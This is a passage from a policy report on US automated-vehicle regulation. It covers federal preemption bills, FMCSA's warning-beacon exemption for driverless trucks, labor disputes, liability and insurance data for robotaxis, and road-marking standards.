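| H.R. 7390, 2026 | Bans on manufacture or sale, and crash reporting rules | Safety cases, crash reports and mileage | Approved by a House subcommittee |
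| H.R. 8870, 2026 | Safety rules for commercial vehicles, as existing law does | Safety cases for commercial vehicles | Approved by a House committee |

### Uniformity before or after a federal standard

Industry groups and Republican sponsors say companies need one set of rules to expand across the country. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told the House hearing in January that national standards would help the United States lead other countries and deploy the vehicles quickly. Representative Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, argued that the technology could save lives by reducing human error, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If automated vehicles are safer, a state that keeps them out for political reasons puts its residents at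 greater risk on the road.

Not all opponents object to a national law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the draft "incredibly important" but wanted more data, especially on vehicles that stop unexpectedly and obstruct emergency crews. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the bill "deeply flawed". Unions, which worry about drivers' jobs, also opposed it.

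Brooks identified the bill's main weakness, which is that a company could gain protection from a state ban by writing a document that no federal official had read. In 2018, Feinstein and her colleagues objected to much the same arrangement, in which states would lose authority before NHTSA had shown that it could take over their work. State regulators have also proved useful, as when California barred Waymo from freeways days before the company filed its recall over vehicles driving into closed lanes.

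The sponsors reasonably answer that NHTSA could take many years to finish its standards, and that every state ban would remain in force until then if preemption had to wait for them. Congress could compromise by making preemption depend on a review of the safety case by NHTSA or an independent assessor, and by explicitly letting states suspend vehicles that prove dangerous. This would give companies access to more states without making the public rely on a safety case that no one had reviewed.

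### How far the patchwork delayed services

Waymo opened its services long after states allowed them, which suggests that state rules did not hold it back.

| City | Paid driverless service allowed | Waymo opened to everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | September 2017 | March 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
| Phoenix | March 2018 | October 2020 | 2 years 7 months |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | June 2024 | 10 months |
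| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |

The shorter gaps in California do not mean that its rules were better, because by the time the CPUC gave permission, Waymo had a working service in Phoenix and could expand faster. In San Francisco, Waymo was already giving some people free driverless rides and began charging soon after the commission's vote, so the permit process probably cost it several months of fares rather than years.

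Waymo reached 14 cities in seven states without uniform rules. But each new state brought legal work, which burdens a small company more than a subsidiary of Alphabet. Small companies may have stayed out of some states for that reason, which would not show up in a count of Waymo's cities.

New York is the clearest case of a state keeping out a service that a company wanted to offer. Even there, the law cannot explain most of the delay since 2013. Waymo received its first permit to test in New York City only in August 2025, for eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel, and nobody knows how soon it could have removed the specialist. But Waymo now runs driverless cars in other large, crowded cities, and since September 2026 in Denver, which has snowy winters, so each further year that New York keeps its rule is more likely than the past years to be a year of lost service.

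## Driverless trucks under rules for human drivers

A robotaxi can stay in a state that allows it, but many freight trucks have to cross state lines. Federal rules also cover more of trucking than of private driving. NHTSA sets standards for how companies build both cars and trucks. Another DOT agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), regulates how companies operate trucks in interstate commerce and sets drivers' qualifications. States issue commercial licenses but must follow federal minimum standards. The federal government wrote most of its trucking rules for trucks with a person in the cab.

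### Rules written for a person in the cab

A driver hauling freight between states may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. The driver must also pass a medical examination at least every two years. These rules keep tired or ill people from driving, and computers don't get tired or ill. DOT wrote in its 2018 guidance that the rules on hours, medical fitness, licenses and drug tests do not apply to a truck that needs no human operator. Companies could gain a lot, because a truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest can keep moving for most of the day.

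Inspection is harder to set aside, since brakes and tires wear out whether or not a person is driving. Drivers must be satisfied that a truck is in safe working order before they set off. State officers also stop trucks on the road to check the driver's license, medical certificate and log. They ask the driver to work the lights and brakes, which they can't do when the cab is empty. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspection officials and trucking companies, has devised an alternative in which trained staff inspect the truck more thoroughly before it leaves. The truck then signals to officers along the route that it has passed.

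The longest dispute has been over the rule that drivers of stopped trucks must set out warning devices, which a driverless truck cannot do. If a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out the devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Near a curve or the top of a hill, the driver must place them where approaching traffic can see them in time.

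### The petition for warning beacons

Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, and Aurora, which specializes in self-driving trucks, asked for a five-year exemption to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA (2023) published their request in March of that year. It drew 51 comments, of which 25 were broadly in favor, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral.

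The companies submitted two studies. In the first, which Waymo paid for, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive around a test track, where they came upon a stopped truck. In the second, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Aurora reported that similar shares of drivers responded to the beacons and the triangles, at similar distances.

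FMCSA refused the request on December 27, 2024, and explained why in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). The law allows an exemption only if it is likely to be at least as safe as the rule, and the agency found several gaps in the evidence:

- Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether drivers had reacted to the beacons or simply to the truck.
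- Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. They did slightly better than triangles overall but worse in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting.
- People apparently switched on the beacons in both studies, so the studies did not show that an automated driving system would do it reliably.
- The request covered every company with driverless trucks, anywhere in the country, and "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

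The agency was especially worried about curves. In Waymo's daytime test, only 9 of 12 drivers noticed the truck with beacons after a curve, while all 12 noticed the one with triangles. This is weak evidence against the beacons. If three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck with either device, all three would end up in the beacon group by chance about one time in nine. But the companies had to show that the beacons were likely to be as safe as triangles, and the test was too small to show that either.

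A better reason for concern is the beacon's position. It is on the cab, some 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, while the farthest triangle on a divided highway is 200 feet behind the trailer. An approaching driver would have to see the beacon from about 260 feet farther away to get the same warning, which is easy on a straight road at night but may be impossible around a bend. However, the companies said that beacons would start flashing at once, while a driver has ten minutes to set out triangles.

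### From refusal to exemption

Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025. FMCSA granted a waiver that October and the company said it would withdraw the case, so the court never had to decide it, according to Aurora's *An update on warning beacons*. A waiver lasts at most three months, and the agency can grant one without asking for public comment.

The table compares the agency's objections in 2024 with the terms in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025).

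| Objection in 2024 | Terms of the first waiver |
|---|---|
| The description of the beacons was too vague | Amber lights of a set brightness, at least 100 inches above the ground |
| The companies had not shown how they would handle a power failure | Redundant power sources |
| The agency could not easily monitor compliance | Crash reports within five days, and a final report on mileage and beacon use |
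| Nobody had shown that the system would turn the beacons on | Beacons must be on within ten minutes |
| The studies said too little about curves | No specific condition, but trucks must drive mainly on Interstates |
| The exemption would cover the whole industry | Still open to any company that notifies FMCSA and certifies that it can comply |

The waiver addressed the objections about equipment and monitoring well but did not address the one about scope. FMCSA granted it without requiring a new study of how drivers respond. The change of administration in January 2025 probably influenced the decision as much as any change in the evidence.

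FMCSA kept renewing the waiver while Aurora applied for a longer exemption. The company submitted the same two studies from 2022, along with its results from the first three months, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Aurora reported that 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles without a beacon failing or anyone hitting a stopped truck with its beacons on.

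That is limited evidence, because the beacons had flashed for less than ten hours in total. Kalra and Paddock's method for judging a record without deaths also works here. Ten hours without a crash can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one crash per 3.3 hours of flashing. No regulator would accept anything close to that rate. The later waivers gave the agency more data, but a fleet of this size produces it slowly because trucks seldom stop on the highway.

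FMCSA granted the five-year exemption in October 2026, Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons*. It runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031, and is open to other companies that meet its conditions, according to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026). Companies must turn the beacons on within five minutes, use them only where they have validated the truck to drive itself, and report every year. The exemption does not cover trucks carrying hazardous materials.

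Based on the earlier studies and test data, and on the new conditions, FMCSA concluded that the beacons were at least as safe as triangles. It also emphasized that drivers would no longer have to walk into traffic to set out triangles. In 2024, the agency had disregarded that benefit because the request concerned trucks without drivers. The benefit was more relevant to Aurora's new application, which also covered automated trucks with a driver aboard, but it is still a poor reason to approve beacons for trucks without drivers.

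### Trucks in service

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, while the triangle rule still applied to its trucks. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, had written to NHTSA about Google's car in 2015. Within weeks of the launch, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said the trucks did not need one. The change resulted from PACCAR's request, not a federal rule, but it meant that someone in the cab could set out triangles.

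The refusal therefore did not stop Aurora from starting, but it would have become expensive once the company ran many trucks with no one aboard, because a crew would have had to reach any stopped truck within ten minutes. At 60 miles an hour, a crew could cover ten miles in either direction, so the roughly 240-mile route from Dallas to Houston would have needed about 12 crews on call. The waiver removed that cost about five months after the first deliveries.

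Driverless truck fleets are still small. In April 2026, Aurora had 109 trucks of the heaviest class and expected to have more than 200 with Level 4 systems by the end of the year. The United States has roughly three million tractor-trailers, so 200 would be about one in 15,000. Aurora projects thousands within five years. Roush, which equips the trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

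Aurora was also not yet making much use of its trucks' ability to drive without rest. If all 34 trucks ran throughout the first waiver, each averaged about 160 miles a day, which a human driver can cover in around three hours.

Kodiak has also notified FMCSA that it is using the waiver, and it planned to begin driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. In September the company said its safety case was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), though that figure measures progress through work the company set for itself. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas.

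### What the House bill would change

These companies operate under exemptions and old rules because FMCSA has not finished a rule for driverless trucks. It was already working on one in 2024, and automated trucks were still on its list of planned rules in July 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda*).

H.R. 8870, the highway bill that a House committee approved in May 2026, would permit beacons as warning devices on all commercial trucks and buses, including those with human drivers, so companies would not need to renew the exemption in 2031. It would also give DOT two years to write a standard requiring a manufacturer's safety case to show that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

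The bill would also apply some of the limits on human drivers to people who work outside the truck. Peters and colleagues explain that time a remote or backup driver spends monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the rules on hours. Those workers would need the right license and have to be in the United States. A committee including unions, companies, police and safety groups would advise DOT on how many trucks one person may safely oversee. A company would save most of what it spends on drivers if one person could oversee 20 trucks, but less than half if the limit were two.

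DOT could not exempt automated trucks from inspection requirements, though the committee could recommend procedures that suit them. Trucks carrying hazardous materials that require placards, and vehicles carrying mainly children, would need a human operator aboard. The bill would require DOT to show safety violations by automated trucks and buses in FMCSA's National Consumer Complaint Database, which would make problems easier for the public to find. Grants would help train people to operate and maintain the vehicles and would support jobs for professional drivers.

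### Jobs, safety and the dispute in California

Fagnant and Kockelman predicted in 2013 that driverless trucks might face significant resistance from labor groups such as the Teamsters and from the freight railroads that compete with trucking. The Teamsters did resist, backing bills to require a person aboard heavy automated trucks. California's legislature passed these bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

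California had long excluded heavy trucks from its permits for automated vehicles, until its Department of Motor Vehicles wrote rules to admit them. Teamsters California, which wants the rules repealed, sued the department in August 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test heavy trucks.

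The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous and will take jobs, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. *Autonomous Now* (McGillis, 2023), a report for the free-market Manhattan Institute, estimates that errors by truck drivers cause about 2,400 deaths a year. It multiplies some 5,000 annual deaths by 55%, the share of crashes in which a truck was the critical reason, and by 87%, the share of those in which the truck's driver was responsible. The percentages come from a federal study that included crashes with injuries but no deaths, so they may not hold for fatal crashes alone. The estimate also shows only how many deaths a perfect driver might prevent, and automated trucks have no record comparable to Waymo's from which to judge how close they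 come to that.

McGillis considered lower costs the bigger attraction and thought automation might cut the cost of trucking by 30%. Much of that saving would come from not paying drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the trucks will only fill jobs nobody wants. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, has long disputed that there is a shortage and blames poor pay and conditions for high turnover. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living. A few hundred automated trucks have not displaced many of them, but drivers have good reason to worry about the thousands that Aurora plans.

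The unions and OOIDA also raised safety objections, which deserve an answer regardless of the groups' interest in jobs. They told FMCSA that the beacon studies were inadequate, and in 2024 the agency largely agreed. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups pointed out that automated trucks had no performance standards to meet. A fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, so a software fault could do far more harm than one in a car. Two other safety advocates, the Institute for Safer Trucking and the National Fraternal Order of Police, supported the beacons. The institute did so partly because drivers risk their lives setting out triangles.

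Requiring a person aboard every truck would address some of these objections, because that person could set out triangles, talk to inspectors and deal with a breakdown. But that person would cost nearly as much as a driver, leaving companies little reason to automate. A reviewed safety case and public crash and mileage data would address the danger more directly. The bill's training grants are a modest start on protecting drivers' incomes. If that is the aim of the requirement, lawmakers should debate it openly instead of treating it as a question about safety equipment.

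Federal regulators might be able to override a state law that required a person aboard. FMCSA's waiver already barred states from enforcing conflicting beacon rules against interstate trucks, though it did not give companies a general right to operate. DOT can also review a state's truck safety law and block its enforcement if it is stricter than federal rules and either has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. FMCSA used this power in 2018 against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. H.R. 8870 would confirm that the power covers automated trucks.

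McGillis had suggested the gentler method of using federal highway money to persuade states to accept driverless trucks. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that DOT's September 2026 strategy includes plans for freight corridors that cross state lines. These corridors would help only if every state along the route allowed the trucks in.

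## Liability and insurance

When a human driver injures someone, that person usually claims against the driver, and the driver's insurer pays. A robotaxi or a truck with an empty cab has no driver, so the injured person has to pursue the company that built, owns or runs the vehicle. Policy analysts feared in 2013 and 2014 that this shift in liability would lead companies to hold back vehicles that were safer than the drivers they would replace.

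### From a careless driver to a defective product

Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care and must pay for the injuries they cause by failing to do so. RAND explains that insurance adjusters settle most claims by simple rules rather than long arguments about what was reasonable. For example, they presume that a driver who runs into the car in front is at fault. In the 12 states that had no-fault insurance in 2014, people's own insurers paid for less serious injuries, no matter who caused the crash.

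If the car was driving itself, the injured person can accuse the company of negligence, for example in releasing software too early. The more likely route is product liability, the law under which a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product. State law governs these claims and recognizes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing:** the product differs from the maker's own design, as when a worker installs a sensor badly. The maker is liable even if it took every care.
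- **Design:** the design itself makes the product unreasonably dangerous.
- **Warning:** the maker failed to tell users about a hidden danger.

Lawsuits over driving software will mostly concern design, because every car in the fleet runs the same code. Some courts ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Automated vehicles could have trouble passing that test if people expect them never to crash. Many courts instead weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and some require proof that a reasonable alternative design was available. A claim about software design may require engineers and take several years to resolve, while an adjuster can settle a rear-end collision with a police report and a repair estimate.

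### How safer cars could cost their maker more

Suppose drivers of 100,000 ordinary cars cause $100 million of harm a year, or $1,000 per car, and their insurers pay for it. If automated cars replace the ordinary ones and crashes fall by half, the country saves $50 million a year, but the manufacturer, which used to pay almost nothing, now owes the other $50 million.

| Yearly cost | Human drivers | Automated, same payment per crash | Automated, payments three times as large |
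|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by drivers' insurers | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Paid by the maker | $0 | $50 million | $150 million |

The shift in liability need not stop manufacturers from selling the cars. The maker could recover its $50 million by charging $500 a year per car, and an owner who no longer paid $1,000 for liability insurance would still save money. RAND likewise said that buyers would in effect get their crash insurance from the carmaker as part of the price.

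Self-driving cars could hurt fewer people and still cost more to insure than the cars they replace if injured people win more from a company than they would from a driver. If crashes fall by half, the saving disappears when the average payment doubles, and the cars cost more to insure if it triples. The manufacturer also has to set its price before it knows how courts will treat the cars. In addition, one software error might cause many crashes at once, which is harder to insure against than a steady number of small ones.

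RAND gave the example of an automatic braking system that prevents 80% of a certain type of crash. The other 20% would have happened anyway, but the people hurt in them can now argue that the product failed. A carmaker might avoid those claims by leaving the system out. Carmakers resisted air bags in the 1970s partly because they feared similar lawsuits over air bags that didn't inflate properly.

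### The remedies RAND considered

Congress could limit manufacturers' liability for self-driving vehicles, as it did for nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and older small aircraft in 1994. The vaccine law also created a fund for people injured by vaccines. A limit without such a fund would leave some victims without compensation and give manufacturers less reason to be careful. Congress would also have to define which technologies deserve the protection.

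A federal safety standard might instead preempt state lawsuits. Supporters of preemption argue that an expert agency can judge a design better than a jury, and that companies should not face 51 sets of requirements. Opponents reply that preemption takes away the injured person's remedy without replacing it. In 2000 the Supreme Court voted five to four to block a lawsuit over a missing air bag, because the federal standard at the time had let carmakers choose among restraints. In 2011 it unanimously allowed a lawsuit over a minivan seat that lacked a shoulder belt. Makers of automated vehicles have a weaker argument for preemption than either of those carmakers had, because NHTSA has no standard for driving that a lawsuit could conflict with.

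A federal insurance backstop would interfere less. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers became reluctant to cover terrorism, and Congress agreed to share their largest losses. A similar program for automated vehicles would preserve the right to sue but would be useful only if insurers refused to cover the vehicles.

Legislatures could also keep liability with the operator by declaring that a person is always legally in control, even while the car drives itself. This would preserve the existing insurance system, and one manufacturer RAND interviewed favored something like it. But it would make owners pay for mistakes they could not prevent, and it makes little sense for a robotaxi passenger. No-fault insurance would avoid disputes over blame, but in states that tried it, it cost more than its supporters had hoped.

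RAND preferred to have courts weigh the technology's long-run benefits when they decide whether a design is defective. Courts would compare an automated vehicle with an average human driver and count the crashes it prevents. This approach is difficult to apply when a company could have made a safer system. Suppose a system prevents 70% of crashes, and more work would have raised this to 90%. If the court counts every crash prevented, the company wins and has little reason to do the extra work. If the court considers only the other 20% of crashes that the better version would have prevented, the company may release nothing until that version is ready.

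Delaying a self-driving system that is safer than human drivers can lead to more crashes than releasing it and improving it later. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes a year, a first system would have 30, and an improved system would have 10. Holding the first system back for a year would lead to 70 more crashes than releasing it. Releasing it and improving it a year later would lead to 20 more crashes than if the improved system had been available from the start. Because companies can update software after sale, a court could ask whether a company improved its system as soon as it reasonably could. This test would protect companies that release a system early but still hold them responsible if they neglect to improve it.

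RAND did not recommend that Congress act yet. But it saw that uncertainty about liability could prolong itself by discouraging companies from releasing the vehicles, because courts could settle the rules only after the vehicles were released and somebody had sued.

### Leaving it to the courts

Thierer and Hagemann trusted the courts to adapt. They cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who saw no need to settle liability before the vehicles went on sale. They took seriously two lawyers' warning that lawsuits might bankrupt manufacturers, especially because the loser of an American case does not normally pay the winner's legal costs. But they still regarded legal protection for manufacturers as a last resort.

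They expected manufacturers' liability to grow as cars sent back more data, since a company that can see a danger and fix it cheaply is best placed to prevent harm. They also thought that if people hired cars instead of owning them, responsibility would pass to fleet owners.

This last prediction came closest to what happened. Waymo grew to 4,000 vehicles without Congress enacting a liability scheme. Because Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the fleet, an injured person seldom needs to work out whether the operator or the software was to blame. The fear that liability would keep safer vehicles off the road has proved wrong at least for Waymo, which has a very rich parent company. Smaller companies may have given up for fear of lawsuits, but there would be little record of them.

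### Insurance requirements

California requires $5 million in coverage for automated vehicles, which a company can provide through insurance, a bond or its own funds. An ordinary driver in the state needs coverage of $30,000 for one injured person and a total of $60,000 for everyone hurt in a crash. Florida requires $1 million for automated vehicles that carry passengers on demand. Texas's 2017 law required no more coverage for automated vehicles than for other cars.

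California's $5 million insurance requirement applies to the company as a whole. For Waymo, which has about 2,100 vehicles there, that is about $2,400 per vehicle and no obstacle, but it is a much heavier burden for a start-up with two test cars. The requirement also protects the public less well than it seems to, because a single badly injured person can be owed more than $5 million.

Robotaxi companies have insured themselves, bought commercial policies, or done both. Standard policies don't usually cover the risks of self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), so insurers are writing new ones. Pricing by the mile suits robotaxis, which drive five times as far in a year as private cars. Browning's *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo is working with Allianz Partners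 on fleet insurance, product liability cover and claims handling for its planned service in Germany. The arrangement does not cover Waymo's American fleet.

### What the claims show

Liability claims, unlike crash counts, leave out most crashes in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo robotaxi, because people file a claim against Waymo only if they think it should pay. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have compared Waymo's claims with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) covered San Francisco and Phoenix. A second study, announced in Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), added Los Angeles and Austin.

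| | First study, 2023 | Second study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Property damage claims against Waymo | 3 | 9 |
| Expected for human drivers | About 12 | 78 |
| Injury claims against Waymo | 0 | 2 |
| Expected for human drivers | About 4 | 26 |

The second study's human benchmark came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than this benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with newer cars with driver assistance.

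The absence of injury claims in the first study is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four were expected, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about one time in fifty. The second study's results are far too large to be due to chance. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes the first study for relying on estimates of how far insured people drive. The criticism is fair, but the estimate in the second study would have to be wrong by a factor of almost nine to eliminate the difference in property claims.

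The unknown size of the claims is a more serious gap. Both injury claims in the second study were still open when it was published, and two very expensive claims could cost more than 26 ordinary ones. People can also file claims long after a crash.

### Why insurers are still cautious

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wants more than crash rates before its members charge different rates for miles driven by automated systems. It asks for credible data on how often losses occur, how large they are, what caused them and what repairs cost. Repair costs could offset part of the saving from fewer crashes. One person told RAND in 2013 that fixing a fender with a sensor in it might cost $5,000.

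A standard actuarial method shows how an insurer can accept Waymo's results and still offer only a modest discount. The insurer mixes a company's own record with the general one, and gives the company's record more weight as it grows. Under one textbook rule, the record earns full weight once the insurer would have expected 1,082 claims. The second Swiss Re study covers enough driving for 104, which gives it a weight of

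√(104 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.31.

Waymo had 11 claims, or 0.106 times the expected number. The insurer would therefore charge

0.31 × 0.106 + 0.69 × 1 ≈ 0.72

of the ordinary price. That is a discount of 28% for a fleet with 89% fewer claims. The rule is too cautious here, as chance could not produce such a gap, but Waymo's record in Phoenix also says less about Denver in the snow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* deals with this problem of pricing a fleet whose operating area keeps changing.

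Insurers also worry about "nuclear" jury verdicts, usually those above $10 million. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warned that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi companies' losses in American courts. If an ordinary injury claim costs $30,000, Waymo's better record saves about $720,000 over 25.3 million miles. One $10 million verdict would then cancel the savings from roughly 350 million miles, which Waymo's fleet probably drives in about a year and a half.

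Part of this difference reflects how poorly the present system compensates victims. A driver with $30,000 of insurance and few savings can't pay a $10 million judgment, so the injured person goes uncompensated for most of the harm. Because a company like Waymo can pay, some of the extra cost of automated driving would be compensation for harm that injured people now bear themselves.

### Settlements and verdicts

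The best-known claims over automated vehicles ended in settlements. General Motors settled with a motorcyclist who collided with a Cruise test car in San Francisco in 2017. Uber settled with relatives of the pedestrian its test car killed in Tempe in 2018, less than two weeks after the crash. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its robotaxi dragged in 2023, above California's $5 million minimum.

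Settlements pay people sooner, but they leave no ruling for later courts to follow. If companies settle the hard cases, courts can't adapt the law the way Thierer and Hagemann expected.

The largest verdict concerned driver assistance. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had a foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023 and settled another case just before trial in 2024.

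The Miami verdict does not show what a robotaxi company would owe, because much of the case concerned whether Tesla had led drivers to trust Autopilot too much, and a robotaxi has no driver to mislead. But the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, and if an automated vehicle made the same mistake, the company would probably have to pay that share as well.

### The arbitration dispute

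Liability became a barrier in Congress because of a dispute over where injured people may bring their claims. Many companies' contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and people may agree to this without noticing when they buy a car or accept a ride service's terms. Tesla's buyers can opt out by sending a letter within 30 days, but most don't know that, according to *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026). The title is overstated, since one of the California trials that Tesla won was an owner's lawsuit. The clauses also don't bind bystanders who never signed anything, such as pedestrians, other drivers, and the victims in Key Largo.

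The 2017 House bill preserved people's right to sue under state common law. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted Congress to also stop companies from using arbitration clauses against people injured by automated vehicles. Several Democratic senators agreed, and the demand helped stall the Senate's bill.

Companies say that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than a trial, and that other industries use it lawfully. They could reasonably object to a vehicle safety bill that singles them out. Trial lawyers answer that arbitration is usually private, so a defect that hurts one passenger may stay hidden from the next. They also object that it has no jury and sets no precedent. The lack of precedent should concern anyone who relies on courts instead of regulation to keep the vehicles safe.

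Two opinion writers accuse the lawyers of protecting their income. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. De Rugy (2026), in *Trial Lawyers and Labor Unions Scheming To Thwart the Driverless Vehicle Revolution*, also blames unions. Lawyers who depend on crash claims would lose work if injuries fell by 80%, but that does not refute their argument about secrecy, and other groups also opposed the bill. Waymo opened in 14 cities despite the bill's failure.

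Congress could allow arbitration of disputes over fares and lost property while guaranteeing a court hearing in cases of death or serious injury. Robotaxi companies would give up little, because non-customers hit by their vehicles can already sue.

### Cars that people own

Privately owned automated vehicles would bring back most of the liability questions that fleets have avoided. An owner might let a sensor get dirty, ignore a warning or put off a software update. After a crash, the owner's insurer might pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which would blame the owner. The insurer and the manufacturer would both need to know whether the car or the person was driving at the time.

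Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars while they drove themselves, and Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for its Level 3 system. No major American verdict has tested how far these commitments apply when the owner has misused the system or failed to take over when asked.

Insurers have begun to experiment with discounts for driver assistance. In January 2026, Lemonade offered Tesla owners about half its usual price for each mile driven with the car's supervised system on. The human driver remains responsible on those miles, so they are a limited guide to pricing insurance for cars that no human is responsible for driving.

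Tesla's plan to deliver Cybercabs to customers may soon provide the first real cases. A car can also outlast its maker. Human drivers must keep buying insurance for as long as they drive, but nobody has settled who would pay for crashes caused by a ten-year-old automated car whose maker had gone bankrupt.

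## Roads, vehicle radio and public research money

Makers of automated vehicles do not own or maintain the roads their vehicles use. Between 2013 and 2017, analysts pointed to worn or inconsistent lane markings and signs, traffic signals that send no data, and the lack of a common radio link between vehicles. These problems hinder efforts to reduce congestion more than they hinder safe driving.

### Lane markings, signs and signals

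A system that steers by camera uses the painted lane lines. It may lose the lane if the paint has worn away, or follow the wrong line if a road crew has left old markings beside new ones. Several people GAO interviewed in 2017 stressed that good maintenance and consistent markings and signs are important for human drivers as well as computers. But every developer GAO interviewed was designing for roads in their existing condition, since a product that needed perfect roads would not be commercially viable.

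Waymo relies less on painted lane lines because it maps each service area in detail before carrying passengers there. The car compares the map with what its lasers, cameras and radar detect, so it can usually find its lane even where the lines are faint. It reads traffic lights with its cameras and needs no data from the signal. Driver assistance has to work on many roads that nobody has mapped in such detail, so worn paint is probably a bigger problem for an ordinary car with lane centering than for a robotaxi.

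Detailed maps help less when a road changes overnight. In 2026, Waymo had trouble with cones and temporary lane closures on freeways, which repainting the lane markings would not have fixed.

The federal government influences road markings mainly through its handbook for the states, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the DOT agency that publishes the manual, had not issued a new edition since 2009, but by 2020 it was working on an update that would lay the groundwork for automated driving.

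The new edition came out in December 2023 and was the first to include a part on automated vehicles. It suggests lines at least six inches wide on freeways, where four inches had been acceptable, and dotted lines that continue the edge of the road past ramps. It also suggests markings that stand out against pale concrete, and electronic signs that refresh fast enough not to flicker on camera. Most of this advice is optional. States had until January 2026 to adopt the edition, and DOT's 2026 strategy includes plans for further revisions for automated vehicles, according to Fischer.

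A separate 2022 federal rule deals more directly with worn paint. It gave road agencies until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping markings reflective enough to see at night on most roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Better markings are a safe investment because they help human drivers immediately, however slowly automated vehicles spread. But local governments own most American roads, and DOT officials told GAO that this complicates any change.

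### What the congestion benefits need

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses a sensor to measure the gap to the car ahead. It can react only after that car has begun to slow, so it must leave a fairly long gap. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also sends a radio message as soon as it brakes. The following car can respond almost at once and drive closer, which lets more cars use the same lane.

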